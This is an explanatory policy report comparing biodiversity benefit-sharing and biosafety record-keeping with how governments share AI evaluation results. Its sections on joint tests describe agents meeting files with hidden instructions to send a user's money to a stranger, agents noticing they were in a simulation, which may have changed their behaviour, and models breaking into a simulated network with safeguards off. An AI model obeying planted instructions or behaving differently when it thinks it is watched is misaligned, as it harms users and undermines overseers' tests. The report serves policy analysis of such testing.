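At exactly $150 million, and before any deduction for the running costs that the fund has to cover, the formula gives these amounts:

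| Who it is for | How it is divided | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries and countries in economic transition | 20% in equal shares | $15 million |
| | 10% by income per person, with more for poorer countries | $7.5 million |
| | 70% by an index of biodiversity that the Global Environment Facility uses | $52.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in those countries | Divided between countries by the same three rules | $67.5 million |
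| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developed countries | Not specified | $7.5 million |

If about 140 countries qualified, each would receive roughly $107,000 from the equal shares, and its Indigenous peoples and local communities would receive about $96,000 more. A small country with few species would get little beyond that, apart from the adjustment for income. A country with 5 per cent of the biodiversity index total would get a further $2.6 million for the government and $2.4 million for communities. Most of the money would therefore go to countries with exceptional biodiversity, whether or not the sequences companies use came from those countries.

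That deliberately departs from the Nagoya Protocol, under which a country earns money from its own plants and microbes. In Cali, the Parties listed the sequences' geographical origin as one possible criterion for dividing the money, but noted that origin data were often incomplete or unrepresentative. The temporary formula does not include origin.

Depending on national law, communities could receive their half through their government, by direct payment to institutions they choose, or both. For communities that distrust their government, how the money reaches them could matter more than the exact percentage they receive.

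The $150 million minimum prevents the fund from paying out trivial sums. Split equally, the October 2026 balance would give each country about five dollars. But it also makes it harder to raise money, because companies want to see how the fund spends their contributions, and the fund can't show them until it reaches the minimum. One year's payments would be enough if the contributing companies had $15 billion in combined profit. A single very large drug company could earn close to that much alone, so a few big companies could meet the target if they decided to pay.

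### Schemes that control access

Two older schemes require users to sign a contract before they receive genetic material. One is the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which its members adopted in 2011. Laboratories around the world send a WHO network samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. A vaccine company that wants the samples signs a standard contract with the WHO agreeing to share benefits, and in return does not have to negotiate with every country a virus might have come from. Manufacturers that use the network also together contribute $28 million a year, about 4,000 times what the Cali Fund has received in total.

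The influenza framework rests on a non-binding resolution and the Cali Fund on non-binding decisions, so weak legal status can't be the whole reason the fund is nearly empty. Vaccine companies pay under the influenza framework because they need the samples and have to sign a contract to get them. The companies expected to pay into the Cali Fund already have free access to what they need.

The Plant Treaty of 2001 also uses a standard contract. A breeder who takes seed of a covered crop from a participating gene bank agrees to pay a percentage of sales into a common fund if the new variety isn't freely available to others for research and breeding. These contracts have raised much less than the influenza framework. The first payment by a user came in 2018, fourteen years after the treaty took effect, when the vegetable seed company Nunhems paid about $119,000. Breeding a new variety takes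 years, many varieties don't trigger a payment, and a breeder can often use seed from elsewhere. Requiring a contract therefore isn't enough to raise money if payment comes late and is easy to avoid. Influenza manufacturers, by contrast, pay every year whether or not a pandemic vaccine reaches the market.

Both schemes also have gaps. Van Vooren and Gevrenova point out that the Plant Treaty covers only collections that governments have designated, and only uses in food and farming. The WHO influenza framework does not cover sequence data, so a company that designs a vaccine from a published sequence may not need a sample or a contract. Seasonal flu samples can fall under national laws, pandemic samples under the WHO framework and flu sequences under the Cali Fund, so one product can be subject to as many as three sets of rules.

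Governments could close the gap by requiring users to accept terms before downloading sequences, as one of the experts' early options proposed. But in 2022 the Parties required that the new mechanism not hinder research, and in Cali they asked databases to stay consistent with open access. Under decision 16/2, databases should only tell users that they may owe a payment if they make money from the data, and ask submitters for the sequences' country of origin. A sign-up requirement would slow down every scientist who uses the data, including many in poorer countries, to collect money from a few hundred or a few thousand companies.

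The same dispute has come up at the WHO. In May 2025 its members adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but left the system for sharing pathogens and the benefits from their use to an annex they still had to negotiate. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would reserve part of their vaccines, treatments and tests for the WHO to distribute during a pandemic. In the talks on the annex, many developing countries wanted users of pathogen sequences to register and accept terms before downloading them, because nobody can enforce terms on anonymous users.

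## How do countries share AI evaluation results now?

Governments that test AI models mostly share their methods with each other and seldom share the results for a particular model. When an institute tests a named model, other countries have no right to hear about it before the public does. The main binding rules are the European Union's, which require companies to report to the EU but do not require governments to report to each other.

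| Channel | Who sends what to whom | Binding? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Ten members exchange test methods and run joint tests | No | Joint reports and guidance |
| Access agreements | A developer lets an institute or independent tester examine a model | Developers choose whether to sign | What the tester publishes, sometimes after the developer's redactions |
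| Developers' safety reports | A company describes its own tests to anyone interested | Mostly not | The report |
| Hiroshima process | A company tells the OECD how it manages risk | No | Every report |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A company reports its evaluations to the EU's AI Office | The Act is, but signing the code is optional | At most a summary |

### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing governments have to an exchange for AI testing. Its members are Britain, the United States, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, Japan, Singapore, Australia and the Republic of Korea. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the name and refocused on the science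 of measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

Britain is coordinating the Network in 2026. *Safer together* (2024), an article by the AI policy think tank The Future Society, recommended a central secretariat and warned that the group could lose its institutional memory if coordination passed from country to country. A permanent office can also lose institutional memory, as the biosafety secretariat lost some while it was rebuilding the clearing-house.

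The United States is still a member and hosted the San Diego meeting. Governments usually promote their own interests in international meetings without saying so, but NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, wrote that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

The Network has published three joint tests. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a proof-of-concept pilot, in November 2024. In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list the United States as a participant, but Adan, Wiaterek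 and colleagues, in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), count it as absent only from the third exercise, in July 2025.

### What the third joint test found

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both parts.

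For the first part, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless requests with a trap. For instance, a file the agent had to read might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group needed care, such as a request to post several tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools only simulated these actions.

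The larger model passed about 46 per cent of its tasks on average, and the smaller one about 23 per cent. These low scores do not measure safety alone, because in the third group an agent also failed if it could not work the tools, and agents often failed harmless tasks (about 30 per cent of the time in English). The testers ran each combination of model and language only once, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. In a few cases, the agents also identified their setting as a simulation, which may have changed their behaviour.

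The results for automated grading may be more useful to other countries. Testers often have one AI model grade another's work because human graders are slow and expensive. In this exercise, people also graded the work, and they disagreed with one grading model on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The grading models were usually too lenient, and they disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A Kenyan official should be more cautious about an automated score in Kiswahili than about the same score in English. A Mexican official using a foreign risk assessment for maize has a similar problem, because the borrowed result is weakest on the local question.

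But officials could not use this exercise to choose between products, because Seah and colleagues identify the models only as Model A and Model B. They explain that improving test methods mattered more to them than the results. In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two more unnamed models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that only these three members ran the hacking tests.

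### Who ran the tests

Adan and colleagues reviewed the published records of all three exercises to find out what each institute had done. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Some other members, including Australia, France and the Republic of Korea, ran their own tests.

Kenya, the Network's only African member, did not run any models, as far as the records show. Its staff marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili for the second exercise. For the third, they wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, which Singapore then ran. Canada, a much richer country, had a similar role, so money does not fully explain which countries ran models. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models and could not, or were content with the work they had.

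This division of labour matters most after the exercise is over. If a developer updates a model, Kenya would need its own access and computing power to check whether its fraud tasks still give the same result. According to Adan and colleagues, the Kenyan institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing power.

They also looked for a joint test after July 2025 and found none. The Network has since concentrated on guidance. After the San Diego meeting, its members listed the points they agreed on, for example that evaluations should be repeatable in principle and that testers should report each evaluation separately. They left open what information evaluators should share or withhold, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

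Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished their first guidance document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests that a computer can mark and is for independent testers who use existing tests. One of its main subjects is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who gives a model poor instructions or the wrong tools may wrongly conclude that it cannot do something. Two institutes could therefore test the same model honestly and get different results, so agreeing on methods is worthwhile even before anyone exchanges results.

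The guidance leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. The last omission matters to governments without their own testers, which would mostly be interpreting other people's results. The members plan to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Access agreements and the British case

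An institute can download some models and test them without asking anyone. It needs the developer's agreement to test most of the strongest models, especially versions that the public can't use. According to *Safer together*, by late 2024 Britain and the United States had made agreements with several companies, and two Singaporean bodies had worked with Anthropic to probe its models in different languages and cultures. These agreements cover the institute that signs them, so letting Britain test a model doesn't oblige a developer to do the same for Kenya or Brazil.

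*Safer together* also raised the possibility of members recognising each other's tests, so that a developer would not have to repeat the same test in several countries. Members would first have to trust each other's methods, which may be one reason the Network spends so much time on testing methods.

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a simulated company network that the institute built in consultation with the country's National Cyber Security Centre. The network had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

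*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs and that the cyber security centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience. A real network might be harder to break into. AISI disclosed that nobody was defending the simulated one and that a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended.

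The models' cyber safeguards were also off during the tests. Ordinary users can't turn these off, so OpenAI presumably arranged it for the institute. Testing without safeguards is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, since a determined attacker might get around them. But a foreign government can't learn from these results how the public version would respond to a criminal's request, which may be what it most needs to know.

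The institute published a summary and a full paper that any government could read. This was more open than the third joint test, because readers know which models the results are about. But AISI had no duty to publish, whereas when Brazil approves a modified maize for food or feed, it must post the decision within fifteen days. GPT-6.2 Astra had also been on the market since November, so other governments couldn't use the paper before the model was available to their citizens. The institute expects to test other companies' models in future, but its results on this network don't yet show whether those models are any less capable of breaking into it.

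### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 the independent tester METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic gave METR a lot of internal data and in return had the right to redact any non-public information, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether its own findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

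METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Readers can't check this estimate against the best evidence. METR and Anthropic's own researchers had that evidence and were still quite uncertain, because much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

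Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If AI research that goes too fast is itself a danger, publishing ways to speed it up could increase the risk. But the secrecy also protects the company from competitors, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more for a given redaction. Under the Cartagena Protocol, an importing government can challenge a company's request for confidentiality, and the summary of a risk assessment is never confidential. METR published the equivalent of a summary, but the agreement was between a company and a private organisation, so no government could use it to demand the rest.

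Even so, the assessment told readers about a disagreement that they would not have learned of from the company. Anthropic had published its own report on the risks of its models in August 2026. METR read a private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

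### What developers report about themselves

Most of what the public knows about a new frontier model comes from its developer. For example, OpenAI reported in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model was much harder to "jailbreak" (trick into giving help it should refuse) than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI based this on its own tests and those of outside testers it brought in.

An overview like this fills part of the gap in the British results, which covered the models without their safeguards. But the developer decides what to test, how to describe the results and what to omit. The developer is in much the same position as a seed company that writes the risk assessment for its own maize, except that no importing government can send the developer's overview back. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. Governments elsewhere can read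 these reports, but California has no duty to send them to anyone.

The Hiroshima AI Process has the closest thing to a common reporting form for companies. The G7 started the process at its 2023 summit in Hiroshima and later agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report on how they follow the code by answering 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD publishes the answers.

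The OECD had 24 reports by late November 2025, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Japanese organisations wrote nine, American organisations seven, Canadian and German organisations two each, and organisations from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea one each. An organisation can submit a report if its country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. Organisations from other countries can't submit reports, but anyone can read them.

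The reports are hard to compare. They run from 9 to 60 pages, and companies were unsure whether to write about the whole organisation or particular AI systems. Thirteen reports described the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of specific models, and one focused more on a model. Several companies marked questions as "not applicable". Bogen and colleagues think this flexibility is part of why such different organisations took part, and want the OECD to strengthen the checks on what companies write.

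The Hiroshima reports therefore contain less about particular models than the biosafety records do about particular crops. A reader may learn from them whether a company has an incident process, but probably not whether its latest model can hack into a bank.

### The European Union's binding duties

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models, including by attacking them as a hostile user might, and to document the evaluations. The Act also lets the European Commission test a model itself and require the developer to give it access. Neither the International Network nor the Hiroshima process gives a government these powers.

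A code of practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it obeys the law. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting it on the European market. According to the Network's guidance, the code requires evaluations to be reproducible and sound, with results that hold outside the test.

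The code is the closest AI equivalent to the notice a seed exporter must send an importing government. However, companies send their reports to the AI Office, which is not obliged to pass them on to other countries such as Kenya or Japan. Companies have to publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove sensitive details. Other countries may still benefit indirectly, since a developer that improves a model to satisfy the Commission will probably sell the same model elsewhere.

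### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

In November 2026 governments and the UN made two attempts to widen these arrangements. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

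The wording lets each company decide when outside testing is appropriate. OpenAI and Anthropic already allowed some, as the British and METR cases show, so the promise may change little for them. It could matter more for signatories that have had little outside testing, if anyone follows up on it.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is very short for negotiating a binding agreement, since the Nagoya Protocol took six. A non-binding framework could be ready sooner, but it would have the same weakness as the Paris Call.

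The UN could build on steps it has already taken. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) lists recent ones, including a General Assembly resolution to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The report, written for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, too supports a system centred on the UN. China is not a member of the International Network, so the UN is one of the few places where it and the United States could agree on rules for sharing results.

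### Countries that can only read what others publish

The International Network covers 35 countries, counting all 27 EU member states. About 158 of the UN's 193 members are outside it, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Nigeria. Some of them may receive results privately from a friendly government or a company, but how often this happens can't be determined from public records. None of the channels above gives them a right to any results.

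The tests still include some of these countries' languages. The third joint test included Hindi and Telugu, although no Indian institute belongs to the Network, and the pilot reported results in Yoruba without any documented African role in the analysis. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African projects that evaluated AI models or the tests used on them. None documented access to a company's model before its release, so their evidence came too late to influence the decision to release it.

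Suppose Ethiopia's central bank wants to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help criminals attack local banks. Its staff can learn from AISI's paper that the model can break into a well-secured network when its safeguards are off. They can also read OpenAI's overview of the slightly older GPT-6 Astra, where the company reports that its safeguards are harder to get past than before. They may also want to know whether those safeguards hold when someone writes in Amharic, which the Network's third joint test didn't include. They could ask AISI or OpenAI, but neither would have to answer.

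## What could a shared record of AI evaluations take from the Biosafety Clearing-House?

A shared record of AI evaluations could adopt the Biosafety Clearing-House's standard forms and its short list of facts that companies can't keep secret. It would also need features the clearing-house lacks, such as an expiry date on every entry. These lessons are inferences from biosafety, since no group of governments seems to have built anything like this for AI.

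### Testing the comparison

A genetically modified maize carries the same inserted gene from one harvest to the next, so a code that refers to it in Brazil also refers to it in Kenya. An AI model's name is less reliable, because the developer of an online model can retrain it, change its standing instructions or adjust the separate software that blocks harmful requests without changing the name. Test results from March may therefore be wrong for the version on sale in June, and a foreign official would have no way to notice.

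A code for each version would solve most of this, as long as the developer issued a new one after every change. If anyone can download a model, testers can compute a short digital fingerprint from its files without the developer's help, and any change to the files gives a different fingerprint. The fingerprint identifies a model more exactly than a seed code identifies a crop. It doesn't help with copies that users retrain, which may have no test results.

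The Biosafety Clearing-House's fifteen-day deadline runs from a government's decision, but few governments decide whether an AI model may go on sale, so an exchange of AI evaluations would need to count from something else. If it counted from the end of a test, an institute could delay posting by leaving the test unfinished. Counting from the model's release would be simpler because everybody can see when that happens. An institute that had tested the model before release would then have, for example, fifteen days to post a summary.

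Governments make other decisions about AI that they could record. A health ministry that refuses to let hospitals use a model, and gives its reasons, does roughly what a government does when it refuses to import a genetically modified seed. For a country that can't test models, a refusal by another country's ministry might be more useful than an evaluation score.

AI test results are also harder to reuse than biosafety assessments. The local environment affects how far a maize assessment applies in another country, while an AI result also depends on the tester's tools and effort. This matters much more for failures than for successes, because a better tester may get the same model to succeed next month. If a tester gets a model to break into a network, the model can do it, and that stays true for as long as people can use that version.

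A model that fails ten runs out of ten could still have a true success rate of about 26 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail every run in about one of every twenty sets of ten runs. A criminal who made fifty attempts with such a model would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Under the Protocol's annex on risk assessment, assessors should not treat a lack of scientific knowledge as a sign that there is no risk, and they should compare a modified organism with its unmodified parent in the environment where it will probably grow. Both rules would help with AI evaluations, almost unchanged. The equivalent of the second rule would be to compare a new model with the previous one, or people who use the model with people who have only a search engine. Such a comparison is informative even when the score itself is hard to interpret.

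The Protocol's list of facts that can never be confidential would be worth copying because an AI institute that relies on a developer's goodwill may not be free to post what it finds. A seed company, by contrast, has to hand over its data if it wants to sell. An institute could write a similar list into its access agreements, so that after a model's release other governments would always receive its name, the general method and a summary of the result. If a developer refused to sign, an institute with no legal power to demand access would have to test the model on the company's terms or not test it at all.

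### What to share and what to withhold

Records of AI tests can contain dangerous information, which biosafety records rarely do. Thurnherr proposes that before the British and American institutes share information with the International Network, they check whether it includes trade secrets and whether a leak could help somebody build more capable AI or threaten national security. If the answer to both is no, they should share it by default. If either answer is a clear yes, they should withhold it from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They should decide anything in between case by case.

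Under this test the institutes would freely share evaluation standards, testing software such as Britain's Inspect platform, and advice on how to run an institute. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, forecasts of future models' abilities, and results for models already on the market. They would normally withhold results for unreleased models, early access to those models, and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

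The clearing-house mainly holds assessments of particular products, and none of the material for sharing by default is of that kind. Most of that material is the kind the Network already exchanges. Thurnherr is cautious about sharing results partly because the institutes depend on companies, which might stop cooperating if they saw their results passed around. She notes that this concern would matter less if institutes gained the power to compel companies to share information, and she expects the framework to need frequent revision.

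The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers tests of whether a model could help somebody create or use a biological weapon, a narrower and more dangerous subject. The Forum, an association of companies that develop frontier models, sorts the details of these tests into three tiers according to who should see them.

| Information | Thurnherr: share with the Network? | Frontier Model Forum: who should see it? |
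|---|---|---|
| General test method | Yes | Everyone |
| Summary of results | Case by case after release, no before it | Everyone, with exceptions |
| Detailed test method | Case by case | Trusted networks |
| Detailed interpretation of results | Case by case | Trusted networks |
| A specific weakness that attackers could exploit | Not covered | The developer and others who need it to act |
| Data used to train the model | No | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies |

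Trusted networks can include government agencies, researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. The Forum does not specify who would decide whether, for example, Kenya's institute qualifies.

The tiers reverse the biosafety rule, under which a company may have to justify keeping information secret. The Forum would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so is harmless. It worries that a report could contain details useful for building a weapon, or simply draw attention to a possibility few people had considered.

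This caution is reasonable for biological tests, and foreign governments lose little by it. A ministry deciding whether doctors may use a model needs to know which model the testers examined, what they found and whether the safeguards were on, but not which virus appeared in a test question.

The exceptions for particular results are more troubling. The Forum accepts that if a test shows a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than an overall risk level. Some experts it consulted want more openness when the result is reassuring, so that outsiders can check a claim that a model lacks some ability. Each approach is reasonable alone, but together they would give foreign governments the fullest records for the safest models.

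The Forum's advice on naming models is also hard to apply. It favours naming a model that is already public, even if the results are sensitive, because outside security experts could help fix the problem. But it also advises against publishing that a particular model has a weakness that could greatly increase biological risk. An institute that found such a weakness in a model with millions of users could cite the Forum's advice either for naming the model or for withholding its name. The Forum does allow wider sharing once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as twelve months.

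Experts also disagreed about whether testers should publish their elicitation techniques. Many wanted them to, but the Forum found too little consensus and put the techniques in the middle tier. It did suggest that testers could publish the number of hours they spent or the general kind of tools they used. This would work well in a shared record, because readers could judge how hard the tester had tried without learning techniques they could misuse.

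A shared record should distinguish commercial secrecy from secrecy meant to prevent misuse. The Forum would keep the data that improved a model's biology scores private, partly because of misuse and partly because the data are proprietary. Its members benefit from secrecy for both reasons. The record should therefore have a field for the reason for each omission, so that a government could challenge a commercial claim without asking for dangerous details.

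Even a trusted tier has to stay small, because each government that receives a file adds to the risk of a leak. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10 per cent with ten governments and about 86 per cent with all 193 members of the UN. The real rates are unknown. A small trusted tier would leave most countries relying on the public tier, which therefore has to contain more than a risk level.

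### A specimen record

The hypothetical form below describes the British AI Security Institute's December 2026 test of GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network. The confidentiality tiers and review date are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | GPT-6.2 Astra, with an exact version code from OpenAI |
| Status | On the market since November 2026 |
| Tester | AI Security Institute, Britain |
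| Access | A version of the model that ordinary users can't get |
| Safeguards | Cyber safeguards off |
| Question | Can the model break into a well-secured company network without human help? |
| Method | Simulated network with no deliberately planted way in and nobody defending it |
| Effort | Hours spent and general kind of tools |
| Result | Succeeded in all 12 runs |
| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time |
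| Uncertainty | One network; a set-up mistake gave the model extra access at the start |
| Outside the test | The public version with safeguards on; networks with active defenders |
| Confidentiality tier | Public: this form. Trusted institutes: full logs of the attacks. OpenAI and the authorities concerned: any weaknesses not yet fixed |
| Reason for withholding | Danger of misuse |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or when OpenAI changes the version |

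Most of these fields have a counterpart on the clearing-house, but the entries on access, safeguards and effort are new. Without them, an official could easily assume that the result describes the product people in their country use.

The uncertainty field should also cover the number of runs. A model with a true success rate of only 78 per cent would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5 per cent of the time, assuming the runs were independent. So the result is good evidence that the model usually succeeds on this network, but not that it always does. The difference hardly matters to most governments, because a 78 per cent success rate is alarming enough.

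A record of a model's failure should have an early review date, perhaps three months away, and a warning should appear automatically if nobody confirms the result by then. GPT-6.2 Astra's success will remain true while that version is in use, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is more likely to go out of date because somebody may find better tools for the model. The clearing-house's own label for stale records never worked.

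### Do shared records need shared methods?

A common form would not make two institutes' results comparable. The Parties to the Cartagena Protocol had a similar problem with risk assessments. They spent eight years on common guidance and then declined to endorse it.

*When Policy Meets Practice* (Hokanson, 2019) traces how the guidance developed. Hokanson works at the University of Minnesota, which had an observer in the expert group that wrote the guidance, and she is critical of the result. An earlier group had concluded in 2005 that general guidance wasn't a priority, because plenty already existed and only needed collecting. In 2008 the Parties nevertheless set up a new group to write a "roadmap" through the steps in the treaty's annex. The group added sections on modified trees, mosquitoes and crops with several inserted traits. The aim also changed, from a practical, detailed guide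 to a reference work that introduced basic concepts.

The secretariat chose the group's members from governments' nominees and tried to balance the regions. Many came from countries with little experience of approving modified crops. Of the 26 Parties that had approved one for cultivation by 2016, 14 had no member in the group. The United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina, which had approved many, could take part only as observers. They had no say in the group's recommendations and at times could not listen to the discussion.

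Forty-three Parties then tested a draft of the roadmap. They were told to try it on actual cases, but each government decided how to do this and who should do it. The testers rated the roadmap on whether it was practical, useful, consistent with the Protocol and in line with past experience. Parties that had never assessed a crop for commercial growing gave it an average of 4.1 out of 5, and those that had gave it 3.6. Among developing countries the gap was wider, at 4.3 against 3.1. Canada, Australia and the United States averaged 2.1. Niger and Mauritania, which had done no risk assessments at all, gave it full marks.

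Hokanson concludes that the people with the most experience found the guidance least useful. Experience probably explains part of the scores, but experienced governments also disagreed with each other. Norway gave the roadmap 5 and Austria 4.75, while Brazil and Japan gave it 2. European governments tend to be more cautious about modified crops, so the scores may partly reflect each government's view of the technology.

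In December 2016 the Parties only "took note" of the guidance. Some complained that they hadn't had enough time to review the final version. Others thought it went beyond the treaty's annex and feared that endorsing a voluntary document would make it a requirement in practice.

Earlier that year, experts who had worked on real approvals in twelve jurisdictions, including the European Union, had compared the roadmap with an assessment from their own country or region. Nearly half of the roadmap's concepts already appeared in most of the assessments, and about 10 per cent were missing from most. Practice varied on the rest. Regulators who had never agreed on guidance therefore had much in common, and a shorter document covering only those shared concepts might have had a better chance of agreement.

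The clearing-house kept running throughout the dispute because governments could use its risk assessment form without agreeing on how to carry out each step. This suggests that an AI exchange could begin with a common form and leave methods to the testers, provided they describe what they did. The form should discourage rankings, because readers who see scores of 60 and 80 per cent from two institutes will naturally compare them, even if one institute gave the model much better tools.

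Some agreement on methods would still help, and the Network's guidance has a better chance than the biosafety roadmap because the institutes that run tests are writing it. Its likely weakness is that institutes with large budgets may recommend methods that smaller ones can't afford.

The biosafety Parties have had more success with a narrower subject, organisms with engineered gene drives. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024), a decision from their Cali meeting, they welcomed voluntary guidance on these organisms. A gene drive makes offspring inherit a gene more often than normal, so the gene can spread through a wild population. Few regulators had an established method for such organisms, which may have made common guidance easier to accept than it was for crops.

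The consensus did not extend to what should come next. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported divergent views on risk assessment when the Convention's scientific advisers met in October 2025. Their draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management of living modified organisms* (2025), would allow at most two new guidance documents, chosen from seven subjects including fish, algae and microbes. The whole paragraph containing this proposal is in brackets, which means negotiators had not agreed on it. The Third World Network argues that existing methods mostly suit crops grown on land, and that no Party should block voluntary guidance that others want. The objection in 2016, however, was that such guidance does not stay voluntary.

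The draft also had a bracketed request for information on "the transportability of data", meaning the use of one country's test data in another country's assessment. The request contained another disputed phrase, on whether national authorities must first confirm that the data are ecologically relevant. More than 25 years after adopting the Protocol, governments were still negotiating over whether to collect evidence on a question central to the clearing-house. They did agree to share their experience of risk assessment through the clearing-house and to hold regional workshops.

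The Parties later adopted a decision on risk assessment in Yerevan in October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity listed the decision in its closing press release but did not say whether it included new guidance. Agreement on when AI evaluation results are transferable could take a very long time, so an AI exchange would do better to publish results with enough detail for each reader to judge whether they transfer.

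### Objections

If nobody enforces reporting, a shared record could make people feel safer than they are. An official might find three reassuring entries for a model and not know that another institute had found something worse and not reported it. The clearing-house's empty list of accidental border crossings could mislead in the same way. If institutes also followed the Forum's tiers, the most worrying tests would have the least detailed entries.

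Missing records would be easier to spot in AI than in biosafety, because developers announce the release of their main models. Whoever ran an AI exchange could create a page marked "no test posted" for each of these models on the day it came out. An official could then tell a model that had passed a test from one with no posted tests.

An empty page would not show whether an institute had hidden a result. To expose such omissions, institutes could register each test before starting it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, and keep the entry sealed until the model's release. After the release, anyone could see which registered tests had no result. This would work only for institutes that joined, and a developer could still run private tests and publish only the favorable results. Officials who use developers' own reports already face that problem, and they have no common list of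 tests to check for gaps.

A database may also be unnecessary, since institutes publish their papers online. With ten members and a few dozen tests a year, a shared spreadsheet might be enough. The clearing-house was slow to move to a new platform, which is a reason not to build anything elaborate before there are records to put in it. The common form takes little work, and it would be useful even if institutes only attached it to their papers.

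Thurnherr worries instead that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture" in which institutes avoid duplicating each other's work and nobody catches a mistake. She also warns that a strategy becomes harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it. A compulsory common test would carry both risks, but a common form carries less risk because it can hold conflicting results, as the clearing-house already does. If Japan's institute repeated the British test with defenders on the network and the model failed, both records should stay up and link to each other.

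## How could governments be brought to report AI incidents to each other?

A treaty duty to report accidents does not guarantee that governments will report them. The Cartagena Protocol has required these reports since 2003, but in 2024 its clearing-house still held no notice of a living modified organism accidentally crossing a border.

Anyone drafting a similar duty for AI would have to decide who reports, which events count, how soon the report is due, who receives it and what happens to the reporter afterwards. The Protocol's answers may partly explain the lack of reports, though this is an inference. It relies on reports from the government with the most to lose, which may alarm its trading partners by posting a notice and faces no penalty for withholding one.

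### What the rules require now

No rule seems to oblige one government to tell another about an AI incident. Existing rules require companies to report to their own regulators, and even these rules are new. In July 2025 only China and the European Union required incident reports on general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states now have such laws too.

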